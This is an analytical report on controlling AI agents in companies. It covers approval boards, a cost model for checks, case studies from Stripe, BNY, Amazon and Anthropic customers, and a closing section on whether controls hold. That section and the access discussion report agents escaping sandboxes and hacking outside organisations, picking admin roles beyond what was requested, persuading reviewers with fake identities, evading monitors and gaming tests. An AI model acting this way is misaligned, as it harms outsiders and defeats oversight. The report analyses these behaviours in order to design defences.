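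The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval boards than it seems. Two of the four measures are about speed, so a board that only delays changes makes a team a "low performer" almost by definition. Companies may also create boards because their software keeps failing. More importantly, DORA found no evidence that outside approval went with fewer failed changes, even though reducing failures is the main reason for having it. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches fail more.

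Other evidence supports this. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim that Kosli quotes, reports that external approval correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the rate of failed changes. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a review by Britain's financial regulator of about a million changes, in which boards approved over 90% of major changes and some firms rejected none in 2019. A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, since people may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. But that extra care would have to be the entire justification for a board that never rejects anything.

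Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with software staying available, but that sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not. This is evidence against requiring outside approval for every change, not against approval in general.

DORA recommends peer review instead, in which a teammate approves each change and automated tests check for faults. This preserves separation of duties. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, and suggests flagging high-risk ones for extra scrutiny. However, the 2019 survey did not compare boards with peer review directly. It had separate questions about formal outside approval and about having a clear, lightweight process, so it is better evidence against boards than for any particular replacement.

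Peer review may also work less well for changes made by agents. A teammate who reviews a colleague's change usually knows the project and can ask what the change is for. An agent can submit far more changes than a colleague, and the employee who started the agent may not have read them.

DORA's newer work suggests why faster output still needs checks. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises one result as higher throughput but often lower stability. According to Google, increased instability had the second-largest association with AI adoption among the outcomes measured, after increased individual effectiveness. Google thinks the volume of code can overwhelm manual review, and recommends small changes and strong version control so that teams catch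 errors early.

Google's sample calculation uses placeholder numbers to illustrate the trade-off. A company goes from 50 to 56 releases a year, and the share that fail rises from 5% to 6%. Each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, so annual losses rise from $1 million to about $1.34 million. A check that held the failure rate at 5% would reduce those higher losses by $224,000 a year, so it would be worth having if it cost less than that, including the cost of any releases it delayed.

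### A break-even rule

The same reasoning works for a single action. Take a group of similar actions, such as all payments to new suppliers. The benefit of checking them is the number of harmful actions the check catches, multiplied by the loss each would have caused. The cost is the reviewer's time, the delay, and the trouble caused by refusing legitimate actions. Dividing both sides by the number of actions gives the condition for a check to pay:

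share harmful × share caught × loss per harmful action > review time + delay + share wrongly refused × cost of a wrongful refusal

The right-hand side should also include the cost of setting up and maintaining the check, spread over all the actions it covers. The loss should include losses to outsiders, but only the part of the company's own loss that it could not recover afterwards. A check is therefore worth less on an action that is easy to undo.

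### An invoice agent under four designs

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 actions a month for a company's accounts department. Most are routine, such as filing an invoice or paying a known supplier the amount on a purchase order. The other 500 are consequential, such as changing a supplier's bank details or agreeing to a new contract. The company is choosing between four designs:

1. No limits. The agent carries out every action itself.
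2. Approval of every action. A person sees a short description of each one and clicks to approve it.
3. Limits by consequence. The payment system lets routine actions through and holds consequential ones until a person approves them on a screen that states their combined effect.
4. Limits by consequence with staging. In addition, every change and payment waits in a queue for two days, during which staff can cancel it.

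| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Routine actions | 9,500, of which 90 are harmful and cost $50 each | Invented |
| Consequential actions | 500, of which 10 are harmful and cost $5,000 each | Invented |
| Reviewer's time | $60 an hour | Invented |
| Delay | 50 cents for each action that waits for approval | Invented |
| Wrongful refusal | $20 to sort out | Invented |
| Share caught when approving everything | 13.6% | Anthropic's testers |
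| Good actions refused when approving everything | 3% | Claude Code users' overall refusal rate |
| Time per decision when approving everything | 16 seconds | Hossain and colleagues, short description |
| Approving consequential actions only | 75.8% caught, 14.2% of good actions refused, 33 seconds each | Hossain and colleagues, best screen |
| Upkeep | $1,000 a month for design 3 and $2,500 for design 4 | Invented |
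| Effect of staging | Undoes half the loss that gets past the reviewer | Invented |

The break-even rule shows why requiring approval for every action does badly. For a routine action, the check prevents an average loss of 0.95% × 13.6% × $50, or about 6 cents. It costs about $1.36: 27 cents for the reviewer's time, 50 cents for delay and 59 cents for wrongful refusals. For a consequential action, the same inattentive check costs about the same but prevents an average loss of 2% × 13.6% × $5,000, or $13.60. The company loses more on the 9,500 routine actions than it gains on the 500 consequential ones.

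| Design | Loss from harmful actions | Reviewers' time | Delay | Wrongful refusals | Upkeep | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $54,500 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $54,500 |
| Approval of every action | $47,090 | $2,670 | $5,000 | $5,940 | $0 | $60,700 |
| Limits by consequence | $16,600 | $280 | $250 | $1,390 | $1,000 | $19,520 |
| Limits by consequence with staging | $8,300 | $280 | $250 | $1,390 | $2,500 | $12,720 |

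Reviewers' salaries are a minor cost, even when someone approves all 10,000 actions. Delays and refusals cost four times as much as the salaries, and the harm that reviewers miss costs far more than either.

The totals leave out the value of the agent's work. If each action saves three minutes of a clerk's time at the same $60 an hour, that work is worth $30,000 a month. In this example, the company would still lose money on the agent with no limits or with approval of every action. Limits by consequence produce a net gain of about $10,500 a month, and staging raises it to about $17,300.

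### Which inputs change the answer?

With the other inputs fixed, requiring approval for every action is better than having no limits if reviewers catch more than 25% of harmful actions. But more attentive reviewers also tend to refuse more good actions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a short description caught 45% of unsafe actions and refused 8.3% of safe ones. With those figures, the total would be about $54,100, almost the same as with no limits.

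The case for limits by consequence is much less sensitive to the catch rate. The 75.8% catch rate is probably too high for a job in which only one request in 50 is harmful. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, the total cost would rise to about $50,600, still below the cost of having no limits. The design breaks even at a catch rate of about 6%. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but a reviewer here would see only about 24 requests per working day.

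Staging is most valuable when reviewers miss many harmful actions. It saves about $6,800 a month if they catch 75.8% of harmful consequential actions and about $22,400 if they catch 13.6%, so a company that doesn't know how good its reviewers are should value staging highly. The main uncertainty is how much of the loss staging undoes. It pays for itself if staff reverse more than 9% of the loss in time, but it would undo none of the loss from a data leak.

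The company could also add automated review to the routine actions. If the reviewer caught 83% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its early tests, it would prevent about $3,700 of losses. Wrongly blocking 0.4% of good actions would cost about $750. But if the department gave the agent vague instructions and the reviewer missed 81% of harmful actions, as in Ji and colleagues' test, it would prevent only about $860 of losses. That barely covers the cost of the wrongful blocks, before counting the cost of running the reviewer.

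Limits by consequence would cost more than they saved if a harmful consequential action cost less than about $385 on average, or if the agent attempted fewer than about nine such actions a year instead of 120. A better-aligned model therefore weakens the financial case for checks. But a company has to be confident that the rate is that low, and a few months without incidents cannot establish that.

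Rare disasters are the easiest input to leave out because most years' accounts show no sign of them. A $2 million fraud once every ten years averages almost $17,000 a month, a third as much as all the ordinary consequential losses in the example. A daily cap on what the agent can pay out would cost very little by comparison.

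## What have organisations done in practice?

Most organisations that have described their agents in detail give them limited tasks and have a person check the result. Some, such as the payments company Stripe, let agents work without interruption inside an isolated environment and control only what leaves it. It is hard to tell how much safer these arrangements are, because companies report how much work their agents do far more readily than the mistakes those agents make.

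### What agents do with Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending an email. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data. By its classification, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. It classified 73% as involving a person in some way and 0.8% as irreversible.

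Even 0.8% comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions. But if a typical company's agents have a similar mix, its staff could review every irreversible action and leave the rest, more than 99% of all actions, unreviewed.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But some customers may have people check the work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot see.

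The 80% is the share of actions, not companies, that had a safeguard, and it doesn't measure whether the safeguards worked. A coding agent that edits files hundreds of times counts hundreds of times, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

People were less involved in complex tasks, where agents have more decisions to make. Claude identified human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, or because experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, do more of the complex work.

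Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and it found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

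That is plausible, but most interruptions seem intended to get the work done rather than prevent harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more input. And watching only helps if a person can stop the action in time, which nobody could have done in the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database.

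The agent also stopped on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 12% of its stops were to request missing credentials or access, as PocketOS's agent should have done. Stopping to ask is a useful safeguard, but it depends on the model's judgement, so it is a form of alignment rather than a limit on the agent.

These figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. At that time, the longest turns, about one in 1,000, lasted around 45 minutes. Automated review has since become the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an account of Anthropic's customers on the company's own site, reports that the agent now works nine times as long between interruptions. Anthropic also says average use of Claude Code is 20 hours a week, which is a long time for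 a person to supervise it closely.

### Short runs and fixed steps

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they limit the agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot.

Sixty of those 86 said how long their agents run. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It decides how to do each task, but it always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

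The teams also limited what their agents could access. An agent that investigates outages can write bug reports but cannot change the live system. Other agents write code in a sandbox, where the code must pass fixed checks before going further. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

Another team matched its agent's permissions to those of the user. This prevents an employee from using the agent to open records she couldn't open herself. But it also lets the agent do everything she can, which was the problem with Amazon's Kiro agent.

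The teams set these limits mainly for reliability. They said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and that restrictions such as read-only access provide security as a by-product. Of the surveyed agents, 69% retrieved confidential data. A read-only agent can't damage that data, but it may still disclose it in a report or a reply. An organisation that chose its limits to prevent errors therefore needs to check separately where its agents can send information.

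Most of these organisations could wait for a person to review an agent's work. In the survey, 66% of systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. A pause for review matters much less when an agent is preparing an insurance request than when it is talking to a customer on the phone.

Some teams also combined human and automated review. A model scored its confidence in each of the agent's answers and sent those with low scores to an expert. Experts also checked a random sample of the rest, which is important because it can reveal wrong answers that the model scored highly.

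The study does not show that short runs and fixed steps made these agents successful. Pan and colleagues looked for systems that had reached users, partly through their professional networks, so their sample leaves out agents that failed under the same limits. The ten-step figure is also a year old, and many agents now run for much longer.

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, supported the research with gifts, and some of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Several of these companies sell AI agents, but a finding that agents need close supervision would not obviously help them sell more, so the funding is a smaller concern than the choice of participants.

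### Stripe's unattended coding agents

Stripe uses agents called minions to write changes to its software, which handles over $1 trillion in payments a year. According to *Minions*, a two-part account by a Stripe engineer, engineers usually start a minion by tagging it in a Slack conversation. The minion then works alone until the change is finished.

Before minions, engineers wrote the code themselves or with an assistant such as Cursor or Claude Code, as they still do for other work. Both methods require an engineer's attention throughout the task.

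Stripe isolates each run of its coding agents, called minions, instead of asking for permission at each step. Each minion works on its own disposable cloud machine, with no access to real customer data or live services and no open connection to the internet. Ordinary code carries out predictable steps, such as checking code style and submitting the change, while the model handles open-ended ones, such as writing the code or repairing a failed test. If the change still fails after two rounds of testing, it goes back to the engineer.

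Stripe has nearly 500 tools for its agents, but each of its coding agents, called minions, gets only a small selection by default. Separate controls stop minions from using these tools destructively. When a minion finishes, the engineer who started it reads the code and asks a colleague to review it. Even if a minion behaves badly on its own machine, its finished work is only a proposed code change.

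This arrangement was easier for Stripe than it would be for many companies, because Stripe had built the isolated machines for its human engineers long before it had agents. It has two weaknesses. Minions read internal documents and support tickets through their tools, so they can still see sensitive information even though the machines hold no customer data. Engineers can also give their own minions extra tools, and each addition loosens the limits set by the default selection.

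By the second part of the account, Stripe was merging over 1,300 changes a week written entirely by minions, up from about 1,000. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, AI tools helped create more than 57,000 changes in March 2026. At the weekly rate above, minions would account for perhaps a tenth of those.

Stripe doesn't say how many minion runs it discards, how long reviews take or how often a minion's change later causes a fault. The number of merged changes shows that reviewers accept a lot of the work, but not how many mistakes they catch. Those reviews matter a great deal because a change that passes can affect the live payment system, which the minion can't reach directly.

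### BNY's payment checker

The bank BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) describes them as bundles of agents with their own login and email address. One of them corrects addresses on international payments. For example, if a supplier's address mentions York, this digital employee has to work out whether the payment should go to the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.

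Staff at the bank BNY used to fix missing country codes and malformed addresses by hand, thousands of times a day. Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, reports that the bank had also tried scripted bots. The bots needed so much maintenance that, according to BNY's Rachel Lewis, staff were "effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

The new agent reads the address, looks it up in a mapping service, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. BNY gave it a narrower task than the technology could handle, because narrow work is easier to audit. Each digital employee also has a human supervisor and belongs to one team. A BNY executive told HR Grapevine (2025) that this prevents any of them from having broad access to the company's information.

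Checks that once took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and the number of open payment investigations has fallen by nearly 80%. Another agent drafts answers to clients' questions about their payments for a manager to review, so clients hear back the same day instead of days later.

Microsoft doesn't say how often the payment agent chooses the wrong country or how often reviewers notice. It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If they do, reviewers decide faster than the participants who used the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and those participants still approved many unsafe actions. Checking a country code is simpler, but we can't tell from the speed whether reviewers are looking closely.

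BNY found that reviewers sometimes sent back correct work because they were used to the old process. The bank responded with coaching and retraining, as it would with a new hire. That may have been right, but reviewers who learn to send back less work may also let more mistakes through. Adding a few wrong addresses to the work they review would show whether this had happened.

### Project Vend's procedures and managers

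Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up an agent called Claudius to run a small shop for Anthropic's employees. At first, Claudius did everything alone. It quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times, gave too many discounts and lost money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the two companies reorganised the shop. They told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, showed it what each item had cost and let it collect payment before ordering. A second agent took over custom clothing and gifts, and a third acted as chief executive. Claudius still could not pay for anything, so it needed a person for every purchase.

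Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes, and thinks the clothing agent did well partly because its role was clearly separate. The chief executive agent helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and tended to miss many of the same problems.

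Some of the remaining mistakes were commitments outside the agents' job. Claudius and the chief executive were both ready to agree a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Withholding the means to pay from an agent limits what it can spend but doesn't stop it from making promises, so a real shop would also need a rule that only a person can agree to a contract.

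Anthropic upgraded the model during the project and kept changing the set-up, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the new procedures. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains, which would have helped profits even without those changes. The procedures were instructions, so they worked only if the model followed them, whereas the lack of a payment tool constrained the model regardless. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over as customers, they still got things for free.

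### Nuro's overnight research

Nuro gives its overnight research agents much wider latitude. Their job is to raise the driving software's scores on a set of evaluations. An agent studies cases the software missed, proposes a change, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next.

Engineers previously had to approve actions one by one. Vorwerck reports that one engineer, Kai Zhou, started building a system in which a small model would approve the routine 90% of actions and send the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He abandoned it when Claude Code's auto mode appeared.

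Auto mode now reviews the agents' actions, and engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An engineer reviews the finished changes. Zhou still checks one kind of work step by step, reading each review of a colleague's code that Claude writes for him before it goes out.

One agent at Nuro started at 10 p.m., ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes for the morning. This works because the agent can use the evaluation score to check whether each attempt made things better or worse, and throw out failures without anyone's help. Another Nuro team uses the same approach to reduce how much memory a program needs, which is just as easy to measure.

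Giving an agent wide latitude is easiest to justify for jobs like these, where it can test its own progress and a failed overnight run wastes little more than computing time. But the agent could raise its score without improving the software. Vaid's agents did something similar when they wrote code that passed a faulty test. A reviewer at Nuro would therefore want to test each change on driving situations the agent had never seen.

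Zhou doesn't say whether Nuro accepted the three changes, how far they raised the scores or how many overnight runs produce nothing useful.

### Adobe and Garner Health

Adobe's agents keep pricing and promotional pages accurate in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. They build and check the pages under auto mode, and engineers review the proposed changes. Anthropic doesn't describe the earlier process or say how many wrong prices reach customers. That number matters because Adobe may have to honour orders placed at a wrong price, even though it can correct the page in minutes.

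Garner Health has given Claude Code to all 550 employees. The tool connects to the company's systems for customer records, support requests and business data. Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating their most repetitive work.

When Garner used lists of approved commands, the software often rejected commands that combined several steps. With auto mode, engineers use a standard workflow in which the agent researches a task, challenges its own assumptions and then writes the code. It stops to ask a person only when it needs information it can't find. Garner also logs what the agents do, which its platform manager, Evan Magnussen, considers essential.

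Magnussen has also set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Support requests contain text from outsiders and customer records are sensitive, so an agent that can read both and also send email has all three of the properties that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to keep apart. Having a person approve each message removes the most obvious way for the data to leak. But Magnussen describes this as his own preference, and Vorwerck doesn't say whether it applies to the other 549 employees.

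Garner's employees apparently welcome the change, but Vorwerck gives no figures for output, blocked actions or mistakes. Vorwerck also doesn't say whether the agents can read patients' medical information, which would greatly affect how much harm a leak could do.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, similarly uses auto mode for most work but checks every action himself when an agent can change production infrastructure. He, Zhou and Magnussen all dislike approval prompts, but they kept manual control over the few actions that are hardest to undo. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical, but they show that limiting manual checks to consequential actions can work in a busy engineering team.

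### Amazon's disputed rules

Amazon's engineers use AI tools to maintain its shopping site and its cloud business, AWS. The company already required two approvals for some of this work, but its Kiro agent bypassed that rule before the 13-hour outage in December 2025.

Amazon blames that outage on a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change. It also says the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. The harm may therefore have been smaller than 13 hours of downtime suggests. But Amazon's explanation strengthens the case for giving agents their own narrow permissions, because the misconfigured role meant the agent lacked them.

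In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes CNBC reporting that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

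Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and says only that it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. The requirements may have been a proposal that Amazon never adopted. Unless we know that they took effect, we cannot use Amazon as evidence that such requirements work.

The cause is in dispute too. Roytburg writes that a draft of an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

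If Amazon is right, tighter permissions for the AI would not have helped, because a person carried out the action. An organisation that limits an AI to giving advice can still suffer serious damage if employees trust the advice and have broad access. A limit on how much of the site any single change could affect would have contained the mistake, whether an agent or an engineer made it. Amazon doesn't say whether it has added such a limit or whether incidents have since become rarer.

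### Stated policy and actual access

Managers can easily miss a gap between a rule and an agent's real permissions, like the one at Amazon, because excess access causes no trouble until an agent uses it. In a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% applied least privilege. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying the principle that would justify their confidence.

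An agent can also try to grant more access than it was asked to. Anthropic reports that someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. An organisation that lets agents assign permissions should configure its cloud platform to reject administrative roles unless a person approves them.

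Surveys by security vendors sometimes report that companies whose agents have broad access suffer more incidents. Broad access can cause harm, as it did at PocketOS, but these surveys cannot show how much of the difference it explains. Companies that grant broad access may also run more agents or give them riskier work. Companies that have had an incident are also more likely to have checked their permissions and found them too broad. The vendor that pays for the survey may also sell a product to fix the problem. A company could get better evidence by narrowing access for some teams first and comparing their incidents per 1,000 tasks with those of similar teams still waiting for the change.

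## Do the limits hold against a more capable or uncooperative model?

Some limits hold much better than others. No agent, however capable, can spend money from an account it can't reach. But a more capable agent may find a flaw in the software that keeps it away from the account, or write a proposal that its reviewer can't find fault with. In 2026, agents at several AI companies escaped test environments meant to contain them. Even a perfect limit on access does not stop an agent from doing its permitted job badly.

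### Will competition wear away human review?

AI systems are becoming faster and cheaper than human workers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies, governments and militaries may therefore have to "cut back on expensive human verification" of AI decisions or lose to rivals that do. If people handed influence to an AI system to save time, the system would not need to scheme for it.

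Timothy B. Lee quotes this warning in Understanding AI and calls it a failure of imagination. His best evidence is that many organisations could already get much more done by dropping reviews but choose not to. Engineers at big banks complain about bureaucracy, but managers there face legal and professional consequences for approving a bad decision and don't get fired for holding too many meetings. Lee expects these managers to keep demanding proposals they can understand, even from a superhuman AI. He also thinks people will always have something to add. A chief executive who sees a factory blueprint may realise she forgot to mention a requirement, or may know something from a private conversation that the AI never heard.

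One reply is that these managers have never faced the prices AI may bring. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the cost of automating work falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking it rises because mistakes take longer to appear and few people have the expertise to spot them. If an analyst's report costs $400 and a senior colleague's hour of checking costs $80, the check is a sixth of the total. If an agent writes the report for $2, the same check is about 98% of the total, so anyone looking for savings will start with the check.

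But a company that keeps the check still cuts its cost from $480 to $82. It loses only to a rival that skips the check and charges less, and that advantage lasts only until the rival suffers from its own mistakes. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken review where mistakes take years to appear or harm people outside the company.

Lee's examples, such as finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals, are industries where regulators and courts punish serious mistakes. Militaries are a harder case for him, because a slow decision can lose a battle and few outsiders can sue. Bengio and colleagues want governments to make AI developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. They would also require developers to present safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. These rules would put developers under the kind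 of pressure that Lee thinks keeps banks careful. The two sides disagree more about whether this pressure will exist where it is needed than about whether it works.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies after their agents left test environments and hacked other organisations. The investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. If it does not, the companies face less risk of penalties under the Act when containment fails in a test.

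A review step can also remain in place after people stop doing it properly. Lee gave Claude Code blanket permission to run many common commands because he often didn't understand its requests and grew tired of approving them. He concluded that a sandbox was a better safeguard than repeated approval prompts, which is reasonable for a coding project on a laptop. But an organisation can't replace every review with a sandbox, and in 2019 the boards of some British financial firms met to review changes but rejected none. Lee is probably right that regulated companies will keep requiring a human signature on their largest decisions, but Bengio and colleagues' warning applies better to the thousands of smaller ones.

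### Can an agent break out?

A commenter on Lee's article objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and that human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans.

Lee responds to worries about scheming by arguing that organisations have always employed some people who lie and serve their own interests. He discusses tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave leading models conflicting goals, which led them to deceive their users. He takes the results seriously but considers the problem familiar, and expects variants of the controls that work on people to work on agents. He also says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence. The commenter replied that he should have said so at the start, because his argument fails for a sufficiently capable system.

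The comparison with people is convincing when the agent is about as capable as an employee. An employee tempted to hack the payment system usually lacks the skill and would risk prison by trying. An agent may have the skill, can try many routes in one night, and may not be deterred by the consequences. Office controls rely heavily on deterrence, so they may be weaker against an agent even before it becomes smarter than the people who designed the controls.

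In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that a model had for the first time taken over its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December these two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

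| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for a lot longer. The conditions favoured the models, since the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Breaking in was also their assigned task. The result is strong evidence of what these models can do, but it doesn't show that an agent processing invoices would try to break into a network.

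The incidents at AI companies come closer to showing that, because nobody had asked those agents to attack outsiders. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity challenge used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their sandbox. They then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' live systems, and one intrusion went undetected for months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 looked up answers through an internet connection that its testers had left open by mistake.

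The Moonshot and OpenAI cases need different remedies. Moonshot's model went through an opening that a routine check could have found. OpenAI could not have fixed a flaw that nobody knew about, so its best protection would have been another barrier behind the sandbox. A company can prepare for unknown flaws by keeping customer data and powerful credentials off the agent's machine, as Stripe largely does, so that an agent can reach little even if it escapes its sandbox.

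These agents were taking hacking tests, which gave them more skill and opportunity to break out than most office work would. But their behaviour resembles ordinary overeagerness, such as when an agent meets a login error and searches for another password. That agent can do limited harm if it can only find passwords. A model that can discover new vulnerabilities can get around many more restrictions, so the same degree of overeagerness becomes more dangerous as models improve.

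### Can it persuade its reviewers?

In AISI's cyber tests, an Anthropic model tried to persuade a developer to accept malicious code, partly by creating fake online identities, TechTarget reports. An organisation can make it harder for an agent to deceive its reviewers by letting it contact them only through a fixed form, with separate software filling in the important facts.

The form would not protect against the commenter's example, an agent whose plans are reliably good. A manager who reads 500 sound proposals in a row will reasonably conclude that her time is better spent elsewhere, even if the agent never intended this. A good record is evidence about routine proposals, but it is much weaker evidence about an unusual one with more at stake. Reviewers should therefore decide how closely to read a proposal based on the possible loss rather than the agent's past success.

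### Monitoring becomes less reliable

Some automated reviewers also read an agent's visible reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they anticipated.

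In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers similarly expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect. The finding is more credible because OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, so it had little to gain from this result.

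Claude Code's auto mode judges an agent's actions without seeing its explanations, so less readable reasoning should affect it little. But UK AISI also found that when recent models were told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, they more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. This is a more direct concern for automated review, although most agents are not told to escape.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies tightened their containment quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Verma concludes that people can't contain what they can't see. This is too strong for the simplest limits, since a bank can reject every transfer above $10,000 without knowing why an agent requested one. Her point is much stronger for reversible actions, because an intrusion that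 nobody detects for months would last far longer than a 48-hour undo window.

### Harm within the permitted task

Suppose a food company needs a new packaging machine and asks an agent to compare two offers. Machine A costs $400,000 plus $30,000 a year in maintenance, and Machine B costs $300,000 plus $60,000 a year. The agent can read the offers and write a memo, but it can't make payments, sign contracts or send emails.

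The agent recommends machine B because it costs less over three years. The manager checks the figures against the offers, finds them correct and buys the machine.

| Period | Total cost of machine A | Total cost of machine B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $490,000 | $480,000 |
| 5 years | $550,000 | $600,000 |
| 10 years | $700,000 | $900,000 |

The company keeps its machines for ten years, so the advice costs it $200,000. The memo would look the same whether the agent picked three years by mistake, the seller of machine B planted a sentence in its offer calling three years the industry standard, or the model favoured that seller for some reason of its own.

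Every limit worked as intended. The agent stayed within its role and permissions and produced only a draft memo, and a person made the decision. But the money left the company under the manager's signing authority, which no restriction on the agent could reduce.

The manager could have caught this slant by asking how long the machines last, and the company could set the comparison period before the agent reads the offers. But a real comparison involves many such choices, including which breakdowns to count and what an hour of lost production costs. A manager who could check all of them would know almost enough to write the memo herself. Having another person repeat the analysis from the original offers would protect the company better, but it would use up much of the time the agent saved.

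Code can cause the same kind of harm, because a change may pass every test and still contain a weakness that nobody notices until an attacker uses it. Bengio and colleagues warn that future AI systems could insert such weaknesses deliberately. A model can cause harm with even less access by giving bad advice. Amazon found that one of its engineers had followed bad advice from an AI tool and used his own permissions to carry it out.

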